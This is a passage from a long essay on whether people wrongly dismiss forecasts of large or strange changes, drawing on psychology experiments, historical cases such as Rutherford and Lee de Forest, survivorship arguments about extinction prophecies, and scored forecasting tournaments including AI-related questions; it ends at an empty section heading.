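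Forecasts about the distant future also rest on ambiguous evidence, so people may well deny unwelcome ones in the same way. But this would be a bias against bad news, not against large changes. Someone who thinks AI curing most diseases is too great a change to be likely is not engaging in wishful thinking. Experiments on good outcomes have found little bias in either direction. In 1995, Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu collected about 1,300 probability judgments, and people rated good outcomes as more probable than neutral ones in only 30 per cent of them.

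### What "possible" means when the news is bad

People often hear dangers described as "possible" or "unlikely" and have to guess what probability the speaker has in mind. In a typical experiment, a doctor says it is possible that a wart will grow back within three months, and participants write down the probability. Researchers then change the illness to see whether participants give the same word a different number.

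Elke Weber and Denis Hilton found in 1990 that people assigned higher numbers to probability words when the words described severe events. In 1996, Fischer and Jungermann found the opposite, as the consequence heuristic would predict.

Both results could come from ordinary language use. People asked to take "a few" marbles from a tray take more when the tray holds more, because the phrase has no fixed meaning. Likewise, a listener who knows that serious illnesses are rarer than mild ones can reasonably take "possible" to mean a lower probability for a brain tumour than for a cold. Politeness can have the opposite effect. Jean-François Bonnefon and Gaëlle Villejoubert pointed out in 2006 that a doctor may say "possibly" to soften bad news that is very likely, and that patients who realise this will assume a higher probability. So a change in how people read a word does not show that they have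 changed their minds about the danger. Experiments in which people give numbers from the start are a better test.

### Do people think disasters happen to others?

Many psychologists believe that people are too optimistic about their own lives. The main evidence comes from a method that Neil Weinstein used in 1980. People compare their own chance of, say, heart disease with that of an average person of the same age and sex, on a scale from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). For bad events the average answer is usually negative. Researchers have taken this as a sign of bias, because a whole population cannot be at lower risk than average.

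Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued in 2011 that people with no bias at all could give the same answers. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, illustrate the problem with lung cancer, which about 6 per cent of people in the UK get. Suppose everyone knows their own future and answers honestly. The 6 per cent who will get the disease circle +3, and the others might circle −1. The average is

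0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76

These people look optimistic even though none of them is wrong. The answers would average zero only if the future patients circled a number more than 15 times as far from zero as everyone else's, but the scale stops at 3.

Small samples can add to the problem. A group of 25 people should contain 1.5 future patients on average, but 55 per cent of random groups that size contain one or none. These shortfalls average out over many studies, but the problem with the scale remains.

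People's tendency to overestimate rare risks can also look like optimism. Suppose 5 per cent of people will get a disease, but everyone thinks the figure is 10 per cent. Suppose 80 per cent of future patients and 20 per cent of everyone else have a warning sign in their family history. If everyone starts from 10 per cent and correctly uses Bayes' rule to account for their own family history, their average estimate of their own risk is about 9.2 per cent. That is nearly twice the true average of 5 per cent, but a researcher would still record optimism because it is lower than the 10 per cent people estimate for the average person.

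If these statistical effects are responsible, people should seem pessimistic about rare good events, since most people will never experience those either. Genuine optimists would instead overrate their chances. Harris and colleagues asked 102 people about 40 good and bad events, and the participants rated rare good events as less likely for themselves than for others. The perceived frequency of an event explained 58 per cent of the variation in the average ratings, and its desirability explained almost none. Other researchers have argued that the statistical effects are minor. An earlier study by Chambers and colleagues did find that desirability mattered, but in that study one group rated the events and another judged their own chances.

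In a second experiment, 95 female students saw a grid of hospital beds and estimated the chance that a patient would get a bed contaminated with an often fatal virus. Some imagined themselves as the patient and others imagined a fellow student, and the two groups' estimates did not differ significantly. The researchers found no optimism in any of their five studies. In two of them, people again gave higher estimates for severe outcomes than for neutral ones.

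Even with Weinstein's method, several studies found no link between an event's severity and people's optimism about it, once they allowed for factors such as past experience. A 1998 experiment by Kevin Taylor and James Shepperd did find a link. They led people to believe that they were being tested for a medical condition, and the optimism disappeared when the condition was serious and the result was about to arrive. Comparative optimism would in any case be a poor explanation for doubts about human extinction, because extinction, unlike cancer, would strike everyone and leave people with nobody to compare themselves with.

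### Children who call strange events impossible

Andrew Shtulman and Susan Carey reported in 2007 that young children often say improbable events cannot happen. In such research, children have denied that a person could own a pet crocodile or eat onion-flavoured ice cream. Four-year-olds reject such things nearly as often as they reject walking through a wall. Lane and colleagues (2016) point out that older children and adults often accept that improbable events might happen.

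Psychologists have proposed two explanations for why children judge improbable events to be impossible. A child may try to think of circumstances that would lead to the event and fail to find any. Or the child may search memory for something similar and take a lack of matches to mean that the event is impossible. In *Children affirm the possibility of improbable events*, Goulding and Friedman tested the role of similarity with 120 children aged four to six. They told the children either ordinary or improbable facts and then asked whether a related improbable event could happen. The children were more willing to say it could if it resembled an improbable event they had just learned about.

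This fits Yudkowsky's account of absurdity as a lack of resemblance, and it suggests that a precedent can make a strange claim easier to accept. But the children judged only whether an event could happen. An adult can agree that a strange event is possible and still give it a one-in-a-million chance.

Adults can usually tell improbable events from impossible ones. Shtulman and Jonathan Phillips showed 80 children aged 3 to 10 and 101 adults impossible, improbable, immoral and unconventional events. Young children had trouble telling the improbable from the impossible, and the unconventional from the immoral. They tended to conclude that an event could not happen because they thought it would not or should not. Adults who laugh at a forecast may be making a similar but weaker mistake, but these experiments do not measure how much strangeness lowers the probability that adults give.

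### Picturing an outcome makes it seem likelier

Experiments on imagination come closer to measuring this in adults. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record.

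Carroll also asked some students to explain how the outcome had come about, but this added nothing to the effect of imagining it. He concluded that the students were using the availability heuristic, judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Attention alone may produce such an effect. Bar-Hillel and colleagues at first seemed to find wishful thinking in people's predictions for the 2002 and 2006 football World Cups, but a further experiment suggested that people had overrated a team because their attention was on it.

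Trying to imagine an outcome that is hard to picture can make it seem less likely. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues told students that a fictional disease was spreading on campus. Some read about familiar symptoms such as headaches and aching muscles, and imagining these made students think they were more likely to catch the disease. Others read about vague symptoms such as an inflamed liver. Students who tried to imagine those rated their risk lower than students who had only read about them.

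This is the most direct evidence here that adults think an event less likely when it is hard to imagine. It supports Yudkowsky's suspicion that people confuse what they can imagine with what can happen. But the same experiments also give people who have spent years picturing a catastrophe in detail reason to doubt their estimates, because a vivid story can make an event seem more likely without adding any evidence. Carroll's students were choosing between two ordinary outcomes and had little other information, so his results are a poor guide to how large the effect would be for a forecast that people had debated at length.

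### Disaster warnings and human extinction

The main evidence for normalcy bias is that people who face a real disaster sometimes refuse to believe it is coming. The sociologist Thomas Drabek interviewed 278 families who had left their homes during a 1965 flood in Denver. Their first reaction to a warning was typically disbelief, whoever it came from.

The families may have struggled to imagine such a flood, but they also had ordinary reasons to hesitate. Many warnings are false alarms, leaving home is a nuisance, and it is sensible to check with a neighbour first. To find out whether the size of the flood caused their disbelief, Drabek would have needed to compare them with similar families who had received equally good warnings of a minor flood. The term "normalcy bias" describes fairly well what such people do, but interviews like these cannot establish why they do it.

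People who ignore a warning may not think the event is improbable. Barron and Yechiam (2009), in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, ran three laboratory experiments and a field study on choices people make from experience. They found that people can overestimate a rare event's probability when asked for it and still give the event too little weight when they choose. Part of the reason is that just after a rare event happens, people judge it less likely to happen next time but choose as though it were more likely. A family that stays at home as the water rises might therefore have put the probability of a flood quite high if asked.

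*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with a total of 2,147 participants in the United States and China. The median American estimate in the manuscript version, *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, was a 5 per cent chance of extinction this century. Participants wanted society to spend much more on preventing extinction, but thought the chance would have to be around 30 per cent before it became the highest priority.

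Other surveys have found higher estimates. Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley reported in 2015 that about a quarter of people in four English-speaking countries put the chance of humans being wiped out within a hundred years at 50 per cent or more. The figures are hard to compare because the questions differ. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* notes that Randle and Eckersley asked about humanity being "wiped out", while another survey asked about it going extinct.

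Most of these people clearly did not dismiss extinction out of hand. They may still have lowered their estimates because extinction would be so enormous, since nobody knows what they would have estimated for a less severe outcome. A fair test would resemble the orchard experiment. Two groups could read the same evidence that a machine might fail, but one would be told that the failure would close a factory and the other that it would end civilisation.

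None of the experiments described here does this. Most involve small or imaginary stakes, and many concern outcomes that are minutes or months away. In the orchard and bomber experiments, participants could also see the probability. Nobody had reason to doubt the number of poisoned trees, but people who hear a forecast of enormous change first have to decide how far to trust the forecaster. If the size of the change does lower their estimates, it may do so at that point, and this effect could not appear in an experiment that supplies the probability.

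## What history shows about dismissed forecasts and failed prophecies

We can now check many past decisions about which dramatic forecasts to believe. Writers who defend such forecasts often cite experts who called a technology impossible shortly before it arrived, while sceptics cite prophets who announced a catastrophe that never came. The popular versions of these stories are often wrong in their details, and neither kind of story can show how often people who dismiss a forecast are right.

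### The inventor and his absurd promise

In 1906 Lee de Forest, the radio pioneer in Yudkowsky's example, built the Audion, a vacuum tube that amplified faint radio signals. Futility Closet's *Collared* (2008) gives the usual version of what followed. The authorities arrested de Forest in 1912. The district attorney complained that de Forest had promised to send the human voice across the Atlantic within a few years, and that this "absurd" statement had misled the public into buying stock. Two years later, the story goes, de Forest sent his voice from Virginia to the Eiffel Tower.

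Newspapers of the time describe a more ordinary fraud case. The Atlanta Constitution's *Lee De Forest Under Arrest* (1912) reports that the indictment accused de Forest and his colleagues of telling investors that dividends came from profits, and of making false statements about the radio telephone's commercial value. The trial opened in November 1913. The New York Times' *Jury Told of Fraud in Radio Telephone* (1913) reports that the prosecutor, Robert Stephenson, accused the company of paying 12 per cent dividends out of money raised by selling stock, and said the Navy had found the company's telephones useless on ships. The article does not mention the Atlantic.

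The prosecutor's famous words appear in de Forest's autobiography, *Father of Radio* (1950), published 37 years after the trial. His memory was not perfect. He wrote that two of his convicted colleagues received ten and five years in prison, but a newspaper report from the following week, *Swindler Gets a Prison Sentence*, gives a year and a half and two and a half years. He also credits the call to Paris to engineers at Western Electric, part of the telephone company AT&T, and not to himself. The jury acquitted him because, he thought, they believed in his honesty rather than in the Audion.

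Stephenson had good reason to be suspicious. A year earlier, a prosecutor of the same name had opened a case before the same judge against the promoters of another wireless telephone (The New York Times, *Say Wireless Had a Wire*, 1912). The judge sent three of them to prison for selling stock in what the Wall Street Journal (1913) called a bogus system. If Stephenson did call the Atlantic promise absurd, he may have been judging it by its strangeness or its resemblance to recent swindles. Nothing suggests that he doubted it because a call to Europe would change the world too much. He could also have been right about the stock and wrong about the technology. That same year AT&T secretly paid $50,000 for some of the rights to the Audion, and de Forest later heard that its directors would have paid ten times as much.

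### Rutherford and the proton beam

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". The report in *The Times*, quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), includes his reasons. In the experiments he was discussing, which fired protons at atoms, a proton that hit a nucleus could release far more energy than it carried, but nearly all the protons missed.

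Suppose one proton in a million hits its target, and each hit releases 50 times the energy of one proton. The experimenters then get back one part in 20,000 of the energy they put into the beam. They would need a beam 20,000 times better just to break even.

Europhysics News (2011) agrees that Rutherford was right about single reactions. But a chain reaction, in which each split nucleus releases neutrons that split others, needs no beam. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction soon after reading about the speech, physicists discovered in 1938 that uranium nuclei can split, and a reactor ran in Chicago in 1942. Rutherford's mistake was to apply a sound calculation about one method to all hopes of atomic power. Newspaper readers could not easily have noticed this mistake. The Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933), for example, told New Zealanders that experiments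 had proved such hopes to be moonshine, without mentioning that Rutherford's calculation was about protons.

The speech was therefore not a clear case of either heuristic. The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford deliberately played down atomic energy because he feared it would lead to a devastating weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also describes him as fearing that people might release this energy before they had learned to live in peace. If Jenkin is right, the size of the consequences changed what Rutherford said in public but not what he believed. Jenkin's theory is hard to test because Rutherford would have left little evidence of an opinion he was hiding.

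### "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen"

By 1940 some people feared that uranium in Columbia University's laboratories might blow up New York. Harrington (1940), in *Don't Worry—It Can't Happen*, reassured readers of *Scientific American* by reporting that Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in France had recently started a chain reaction in uranium under water, and that it had died out.

Whether a chain reaction dies out depends on its multiplication factor *k*, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. After *n* generations, one fission has led on average to

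*k*^*n*

fissions in the latest generation. If *k* is 0.99, almost nothing is left after 1,000 generations. If *k* is 1.01, there are about 21,000 fissions in that generation and the number keeps growing. A small change in the apparatus can therefore turn a harmless experiment into a reactor. The French had used ordinary water, which absorbs too many neutrons. Heavy water and very pure graphite absorb far fewer, and engineers can also enrich the uranium so that it splits more readily.

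The French physicists warned that their result might hold only under the conditions of their experiment. Harrington passed on this warning but added that most scientists thought the result was "very likely true in general". Anders Sandberg, who discusses the article in a blog post that borrows its title, *Don't Worry*, thinks the error is common. Good evidence that something fails under known conditions is not evidence that it will fail under new ones, especially when people can change the conditions on purpose.

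Harrington relied on an experiment and described the feared disaster openly, so this article, too, fits neither heuristic well. The idea of an atomic explosion was already familiar. Flying Cars and Food Pills estimates that it had appeared in hundreds or possibly thousands of articles, comics, films and radio programmes. Sandberg suggests that this familiarity can invite ridicule, because informed writers enjoy correcting people who believe in something out of science fiction. A claim can then sound absurd because it resembles a story too closely, even though readers can easily imagine it.

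The physicist Otto Frisch, who had helped to explain fission, made a similar mistake and corrected it. He wrote a review that dismissed the danger of a uranium bomb, then began to wonder during the wartime blackouts whether it was true. Early in 1940 he and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a few kilograms of one form of uranium might be enough for a bomb. Frisch rechecked his answer because of the danger of being wrong, but the calculation changed his mind.

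### Clarke's two kinds of failure

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke sorted such mistakes into two kinds. A failure of nerve happens when an expert has all the relevant facts but will not accept where they lead. A failure of imagination happens when the vital facts are still undiscovered and the expert does not allow for them. Clarke put Rutherford in the second group. These are some of his other cases:

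| Who | What they said | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Auguste Comte, 1835 | Nobody can ever learn what stars are made of | Scientists invented the spectroscope, which reads a star's chemistry from its light |
| Simon Newcomb, around 1903 | No known materials and forces can make a practical flying machine | Newcomb was an astronomer who did not understand aerodynamics |
| A. W. Bickerton, 1926 | Explosives hold a tenth of the energy needed to leave the Earth | The fuel does not have to leave the Earth, only the cargo |
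| J. W. Campbell, 1941 | A Moon rocket must weigh a million tons for each pound it carries there and back | Campbell assumed a very wasteful flight; the real figure was about one ton |

Most of these people gave a technical argument, and Campbell's arithmetic was correct. But all the mistakes listed here made the project look harder than it was. Clarke thought that experts who start out convinced something is impossible are blinded by that belief. If so, the absurdity heuristic may do much of its damage by making people check a calculation less carefully when it supports what they already believe, so that "it's absurd" never appears among their stated reasons.

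In *Technology Forecasting*, Gwern describes a related habit of pessimists, who pick one way a technology might work, find an obstacle, and conclude that the technology will never work. Bickerton was criticising a proposal to shoot something at the Moon, and Rutherford was criticising a beam. As with the flying taxis, an obstacle to one approach is little evidence against the others.

Clarke's rule goes too far the other way. He wrote that when a distinguished but elderly scientist calls something impossible, the scientist "is very probably wrong". He based this on a collection of mistakes and didn't count the times such scientists were right, for example about perpetual motion. He also judged some scientists harshly. In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had led American wartime research, told the Senate that an accurate rocket with a range of 3,000 miles was impossible "for many years". The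 Soviet Union first flew a rocket of intercontinental range in 1957. Bush was wrong to say that people could leave such rockets out of their thinking, but twelve years can reasonably be called "many".

Critics at the time also knew the argument that experts had been wrong before. In a 1936 review in *Nature*, Richard Woolley rejected as misleading the comparison between space travel and aeroplanes, which experts had once called impossible. He was still calling space travel "utter bilge" the year before Sputnik. He was wrong about rockets, but the Wright brothers' success can't help anyone decide which other strange idea will work.

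### Aird's critique

Ord and Yudkowsky have both used stories about Rutherford, Enrico Fermi and the Wright brothers to argue that confident denials by experts are not reliable enough to bet lives on. In *Failures in technology forecasting?*, Michael Aird agreed with the conclusion but thought the stories were weaker evidence for it than they seemed.

In 1939 Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and less than four years later he was running the first one. When someone asked what he meant by "remote", he said ten per cent. The physicist Isidor Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Aird pointed out that Fermi may therefore have been well calibrated but unlucky. Wilbur Wright said in a 1908 speech that he had told his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for 50 years. The two of them flew in 1903. Wilbur may have misremembered the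 remark, or he may only have been venting his frustration when he made it.

Aird's best objection, which Yudkowsky's earlier commenters also raised, is that writers pick these stories because the forecasts failed. If experts have made 10,000 forecasts about technology and 99 per cent were right, a writer still has 100 mistakes to choose from. A writer looking for four striking failures will therefore find them whether experts are usually right or usually wrong, so the failures are little evidence either way (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). Four failures in a random sample of four forecasts would be much stronger evidence that experts are usually wrong.

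Readers raised good objections to other parts of the critique. Aird had suggested that Rutherford's error was less surprising because his speech had provoked Szilard into proving him wrong. One commenter replied that this makes technology even harder to predict, since Rutherford could not have known that his denial would provoke Szilard. Aird largely accepted the point. Another commenter noted that at ten per cent, Fermi still thought a chain reaction was probably impossible, so he lacked most of the information he needed. And if experts say "remote" when they mean ten per cent, the public can't learn much from them. Aird answered that people can ask for a number, as Fermi's colleagues did.

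A numerical estimate may not settle the matter either. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, asks where Fermi got his ten per cent, given that his first response to Szilard's worry was "Nuts!" These replies give us strong reason not to treat an expert's denial as proof of safety. But Aird's point about selection still applies, so we can't use the stories to estimate how often such denials are wrong.

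### Prophecies that failed

Sceptics' stories have the same weakness, and some concern forecasts that nobody had good reason to make. The American preacher William Miller calculated from the Bible that Christ would return in about 1843, and many of his followers settled on 22 October 1844. The radio preacher Harold Camping announced Judgment Day for 21 May 2011, and then predicted that the world would end that October. These failures are a good reason to ignore the next date someone calculates from scripture, but they are very little evidence about a danger inferred from physics or biology, because the method is different.

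The famine forecasts of the 1960s deserve more attention because they came from educated people with real data. The world's population was growing by about 2 per cent a year, and India had recently needed huge shipments of American grain after bad harvests. William and Paul Paddock published *Famine 1975!* in 1967. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines that decade, including one in Bangladesh, killed far fewer people than that. Farmers grew much more food with new varieties of wheat and rice, more fertiliser and better irrigation.

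Famine is a familiar disaster, so the absurdity heuristic would not have led readers to doubt these forecasts. The consequence heuristic would have, because no famine on record had been as large as the ones predicted. A careful reader could also have found a specific reason for doubt in the new wheat, which was already spreading in India and Pakistan when Ehrlich's book came out. The warning did not prevent the disaster by prompting farmers to plant this wheat, since they had already started.

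Early forecasts of artificial intelligence failed in another way, by predicting progress too soon. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. A computer first beat the world chess champion in a match in 1997, about 30 years later than Simon and Newell had predicted.

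Simon and Newell's 1958 prediction came true, but not within the ten years they gave it. Someone who laughed at it at the time was right only if they meant that it would take longer. Researchers later made the opposite error about the board game Go. According to Cato Unbound's *Predictions Aren't Very Reliable, Including about AI* (2018), most of them thought a program that could beat a human champion was at least five to ten years away, until AlphaGo did it. A missed date is good evidence that the forecaster judges timing poorly, but much weaker evidence that the event will never happen.

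### Why nobody can record a correct prediction of extinction

We can't judge how dangerous the world is from the fact that every past prediction of its end has been wrong. If a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to record it.

Suppose that 1,000 planets each have a civilisation that faces ten separate dangers, and a prophet who predicts that each danger will destroy it. If every danger has a 10 per cent chance of wiping out the civilisation, about 349 planets survive all ten. If the chance is only 0.1 per cent, about 990 survive. In both cases, every surviving historian finds that the prophet was wrong ten times out of ten, so historians can't use the record of failed prophecies to work out how great the dangers were.

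Philosophers disagree about whether survival is evidence of safety. On one view, a historian should reason that survival was about 2.8 times more likely on the safer planets, and raise the odds of living on one by that factor. On another view, the historian learns nothing from being alive, because they could not have observed anything else. The disagreement resembles the one about random sampling and the doomsday argument. Even on the first view, ten failed prophecies are only modest evidence of safety.

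This survivorship problem applies only to catastrophes that leave no observers. The famine Ehrlich predicted would have left billions of people to confirm it, so the failure of his forecast counts in full. People can also count smaller disasters and near misses, and use them to estimate how likely a larger disaster is. If prophets of plagues and wars had usually been right, we would have a record of it. Survivorship removes one argument for dismissing a forecast of extinction, but the forecaster still has to provide evidence for it.

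Campaigners may also weaken the record of such warnings by exaggerating. Sandberg notes that the nuclear disarmament movement commonly claimed that a nuclear war would end humanity, though it would more likely have killed millions or billions of people. He thinks people who argue that an extreme risk is important should drop their weak arguments, because a group that treats every criticism as an attack on its cause will end up defending bad arguments.

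### Counting jumps in technology

To escape from anecdotes, some researchers have tried to count. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for sudden jumps in measures such as the speed of travel or the power of explosives. It measured each jump by how many years early the progress came. For a trend that had been rising in a straight line, the calculation is

years early = (value reached − value expected) / previous progress per year

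AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. If a record was improving by 2 units a year and an invention beat the expected figure by 300 units, the jump was worth 150 years. The investigation calls a jump moderate if it is worth 10 to 100 years and large if it is worth at least 100. Of the 38 trends it examined, 20 had at least one moderate or large jump, and 15 had a large one. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, laid in 1858, reduced the time a short message took to cross the ocean by an amount worth 2,085 years of earlier progress, according to *AI Impacts*, a collection of the case studies.

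Some of these jumps may come from patchy data, so the group also counted "robust" ones, which clearly broke with the earlier trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that caused large, robust jumps and five more that caused moderate ones. About 32 per cent of the trends had a large, robust jump. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24 per cent. Its author supposes that only a third of those would pass the stricter test, which would lower the figure to 8 per cent.

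Part of this fourfold difference may come from the choice of cases. AI Impacts chose examples that looked as though they might contain a jump, so its 32 per cent is probably too high for technology in general. Even a rate of 8 per cent would mean that a century's progress sometimes arrives at once. But a jump on one measure may change little else. Neither count includes what people had predicted beforehand, so the counts don't show how often people wrongly dismissed a forecast of change.

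### Scoring the futurists

Other researchers have graded the forecasts themselves. In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Karnofsky explains that he and the consultancy Arb Research wanted to grade people who had thought seriously about developments somewhat like AI but had not become famous for being right. They chose the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and graded their non-fiction predictions. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, concluded that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

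The software engineer Dan Luu was much less impressed by the well-known futurists he graded in *Futurist predictions*. He found that those who explained everything with one big idea, such as a coming environmental doomsday or near-infinite wealth from economic growth, generally forecast badly, whether or not the idea was correct. The poor forecasters also rarely examined their past errors, and they advertised a few successes to sell their next predictions.

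The two verdicts differ partly because they rest on different samples. The grades also depend on how generously the grader interprets each forecast. Arb's grader marked one of Heinlein's 1949 forecasts wrong, assuming he meant space travel for the masses, and a reader objected that Heinlein had not said so. A grader who counts vague forecasts as failures will report a much lower success rate than one who leaves them out.

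A list published on a known date avoids some of these problems. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright asked a panel to grade the list in 2002, and it judged fewer than half of the forecasts to be good and timely, though about 80 per cent of those on computers and communications passed. If Kahn and Wiener meant "very likely" literally, they were overconfident. Muehlhauser (2016) later examined some of the same forecasts in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*.

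A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the forecasts were. Being right 40 per cent of the time is impressive if everyone else gave those events a 5 per cent chance, but poor if everyone else gave them 80 per cent. None of these studies recorded how absurd each forecast sounded at the time, so they can't show whether strange forecasts came true more than about 15 per cent of the time, the threshold above which a confident dismissal scores worse than a coin toss.

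### What a fair test would need

A fair test would start with every forecast that people made in some place at some date, including the forgotten ones. For each forecast, researchers would need to know how large its consequences would have been, how absurd it sounded, and how probable people thought it was. They would then check which ones came true. Here is an invented result for 1,000 forecasts from 1950:

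| Kind of forecast | Number | Came true | Average probability people gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, small effects | 400 | 40 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Familiar, large effects | 200 | 20 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Strange, small effects | 250 | 10 per cent | 4 per cent |
| Strange, large effects | 150 | 10 per cent | 2 per cent |

In this example, strange forecasts come true less often, so strangeness is useful evidence, but people discount it too heavily, which is absurdity bias. Among familiar forecasts, the size of the consequence is also useful evidence, and people allow for it correctly. Among strange forecasts, size doesn't affect how often they come true, yet people still halve the probability when the consequence is large. That error is due to the consequence heuristic. A collection of famous mistakes could not separate these effects.

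The forecasts would have to be similar in other ways, such as how detailed they were and how long they had to come true. The sample would also have to be large, because all the forecasts in a small sample of unlikely ones can easily fail.

Grading thousands of old forecasts by hand would take years. *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see* describes promising early results from getting language models to do much of what Arb did. That could help with checking outcomes, but it would not recover how a forecast sounded at the time. Nobody today can react to the promise of a telephone call to Paris as a juror did in 1913, and a language model trained on later history has the same problem. Researchers would need letters, reviews and newspaper reports from the period, which exist mostly for claims that somebody found worth mocking or praising. Starting with new forecasts is easier,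 because researchers can ask people for their probabilities before anyone knows the outcome, as the organisers of forecasting tournaments do.

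## How forecasts of large changes have scored in tournaments and markets

The organisers of a forecasting tournament score every forecast, including the dull ones, and can score a rule of thumb the same way. In a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, individual forecasters did no better than a rule of always forecasting no change, but they also greatly underestimated progress in AI.

### How to score a rule of thumb

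Many tournaments use the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a tournament asks about 100 dramatic events and five of them happen. Someone who says 0 per cent every time averages 0.05, and someone who says 20 per cent every time averages 0.07. Always saying 0 per cent can therefore beat forecasters who take dramatic events seriously but can't tell which ones will happen. A forecaster who gives 50 per cent to ten events, including the five that happen, and 0 per cent to the rest does better than both, averaging 0.025.

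The score also distinguishes poorly between small probabilities. If each event has a 1 per cent chance, a forecaster who says 3 per cent scores only 0.0004 worse on average than one who says 1 per cent. The organisers would need about 400 independent questions to be fairly sure that the difference was not luck. If the true chance is 0.1 per cent and the forecaster says 0.3 per cent, they would need about 4,000. Threefold errors like these matter a great deal when the event is a catastrophe.

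### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the others were experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers designed its four stages of discussion to encourage accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

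Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Questions that resolve within a few years may therefore fail to distinguish between the two camps, even if one of them is badly wrong about the rest of the century.

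By mid-2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. These are some of the results from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The figures are the probabilities each group gave to what happened for the AI questions, and median forecasts for the climate questions.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3 per cent | 8.6 per cent | Yes, in July 2025 |
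| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3 per cent | 21.4 per cent | Much higher than expected |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2 per cent | 25 per cent | Much higher than expected |
| AI's score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1 per cent | 43.5 per cent | Much higher than expected |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
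| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

Superforecasters gave the four AI outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts gave them 24.6 per cent. The same rapid improvement in language models contributed to all four, so a forecaster who misjudged that trend would have got all four questions wrong.

Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting too much progress. The experts forecast that machines would capture 60 times as much carbon dioxide as the machines actually did, and the superforecasters forecast 32 times as much. The superforecasters expected less technical progress than the experts on all six questions in the table, which made them less accurate on AI but more accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally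 accurate.

The forecasters more likely misjudged particular trends than doubted every big advance, because general doubt would have led them to expect too little from hydrogen and carbon capture as well. The AI results are also weak evidence about the consequence heuristic, because none of those outcomes would have changed the world much by itself. A machine winning a medal in a school mathematics contest is strange but has few direct effects, so if either heuristic contributed to the forecast of 2.3 per cent, it was probably the absurdity heuristic.

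### "No change" and "no change in the trend"

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that the algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median forecasts beat the no-change algorithm, but they did not beat the trend algorithm.

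If a quantity has been doubling every year, the no-change algorithm predicts that it will be the same in eight years, while the extrapolation algorithm predicts that it will be 256 times as large. Anyone who cites the tournament in support of "nothing ever happens" has to explain why they prefer the no-change algorithm to extrapolation, which predicts enormous changes wherever growth is fast.

Extrapolation works best where someone can measure a steady trend. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that some people forecast AI's abilities well by taking such trends seriously "even if they sound sci-fi". Nardo judged that the technical forecasts in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, had held up, including chatbots and then AI agents, while those about politics and culture mostly had not. People who dismissed the technical ideas as science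 fiction would have done worse than people who extrapolated the trend, but there is no comparable trend for how voters or governments will react.

Participants' short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risks, so the scores do not show whose estimates of human extinction to believe. A superforecaster's record is a weak reason to prefer a low estimate, and the results so far give no added reason to trust a high estimate because it comes from an AI expert. But 38 short-range questions reveal little about anyone's skill at judging events decades away, so the test could have missed a real relationship. The next large group of questions will resolve in 2030.

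### A Millennium Prize problem within a year

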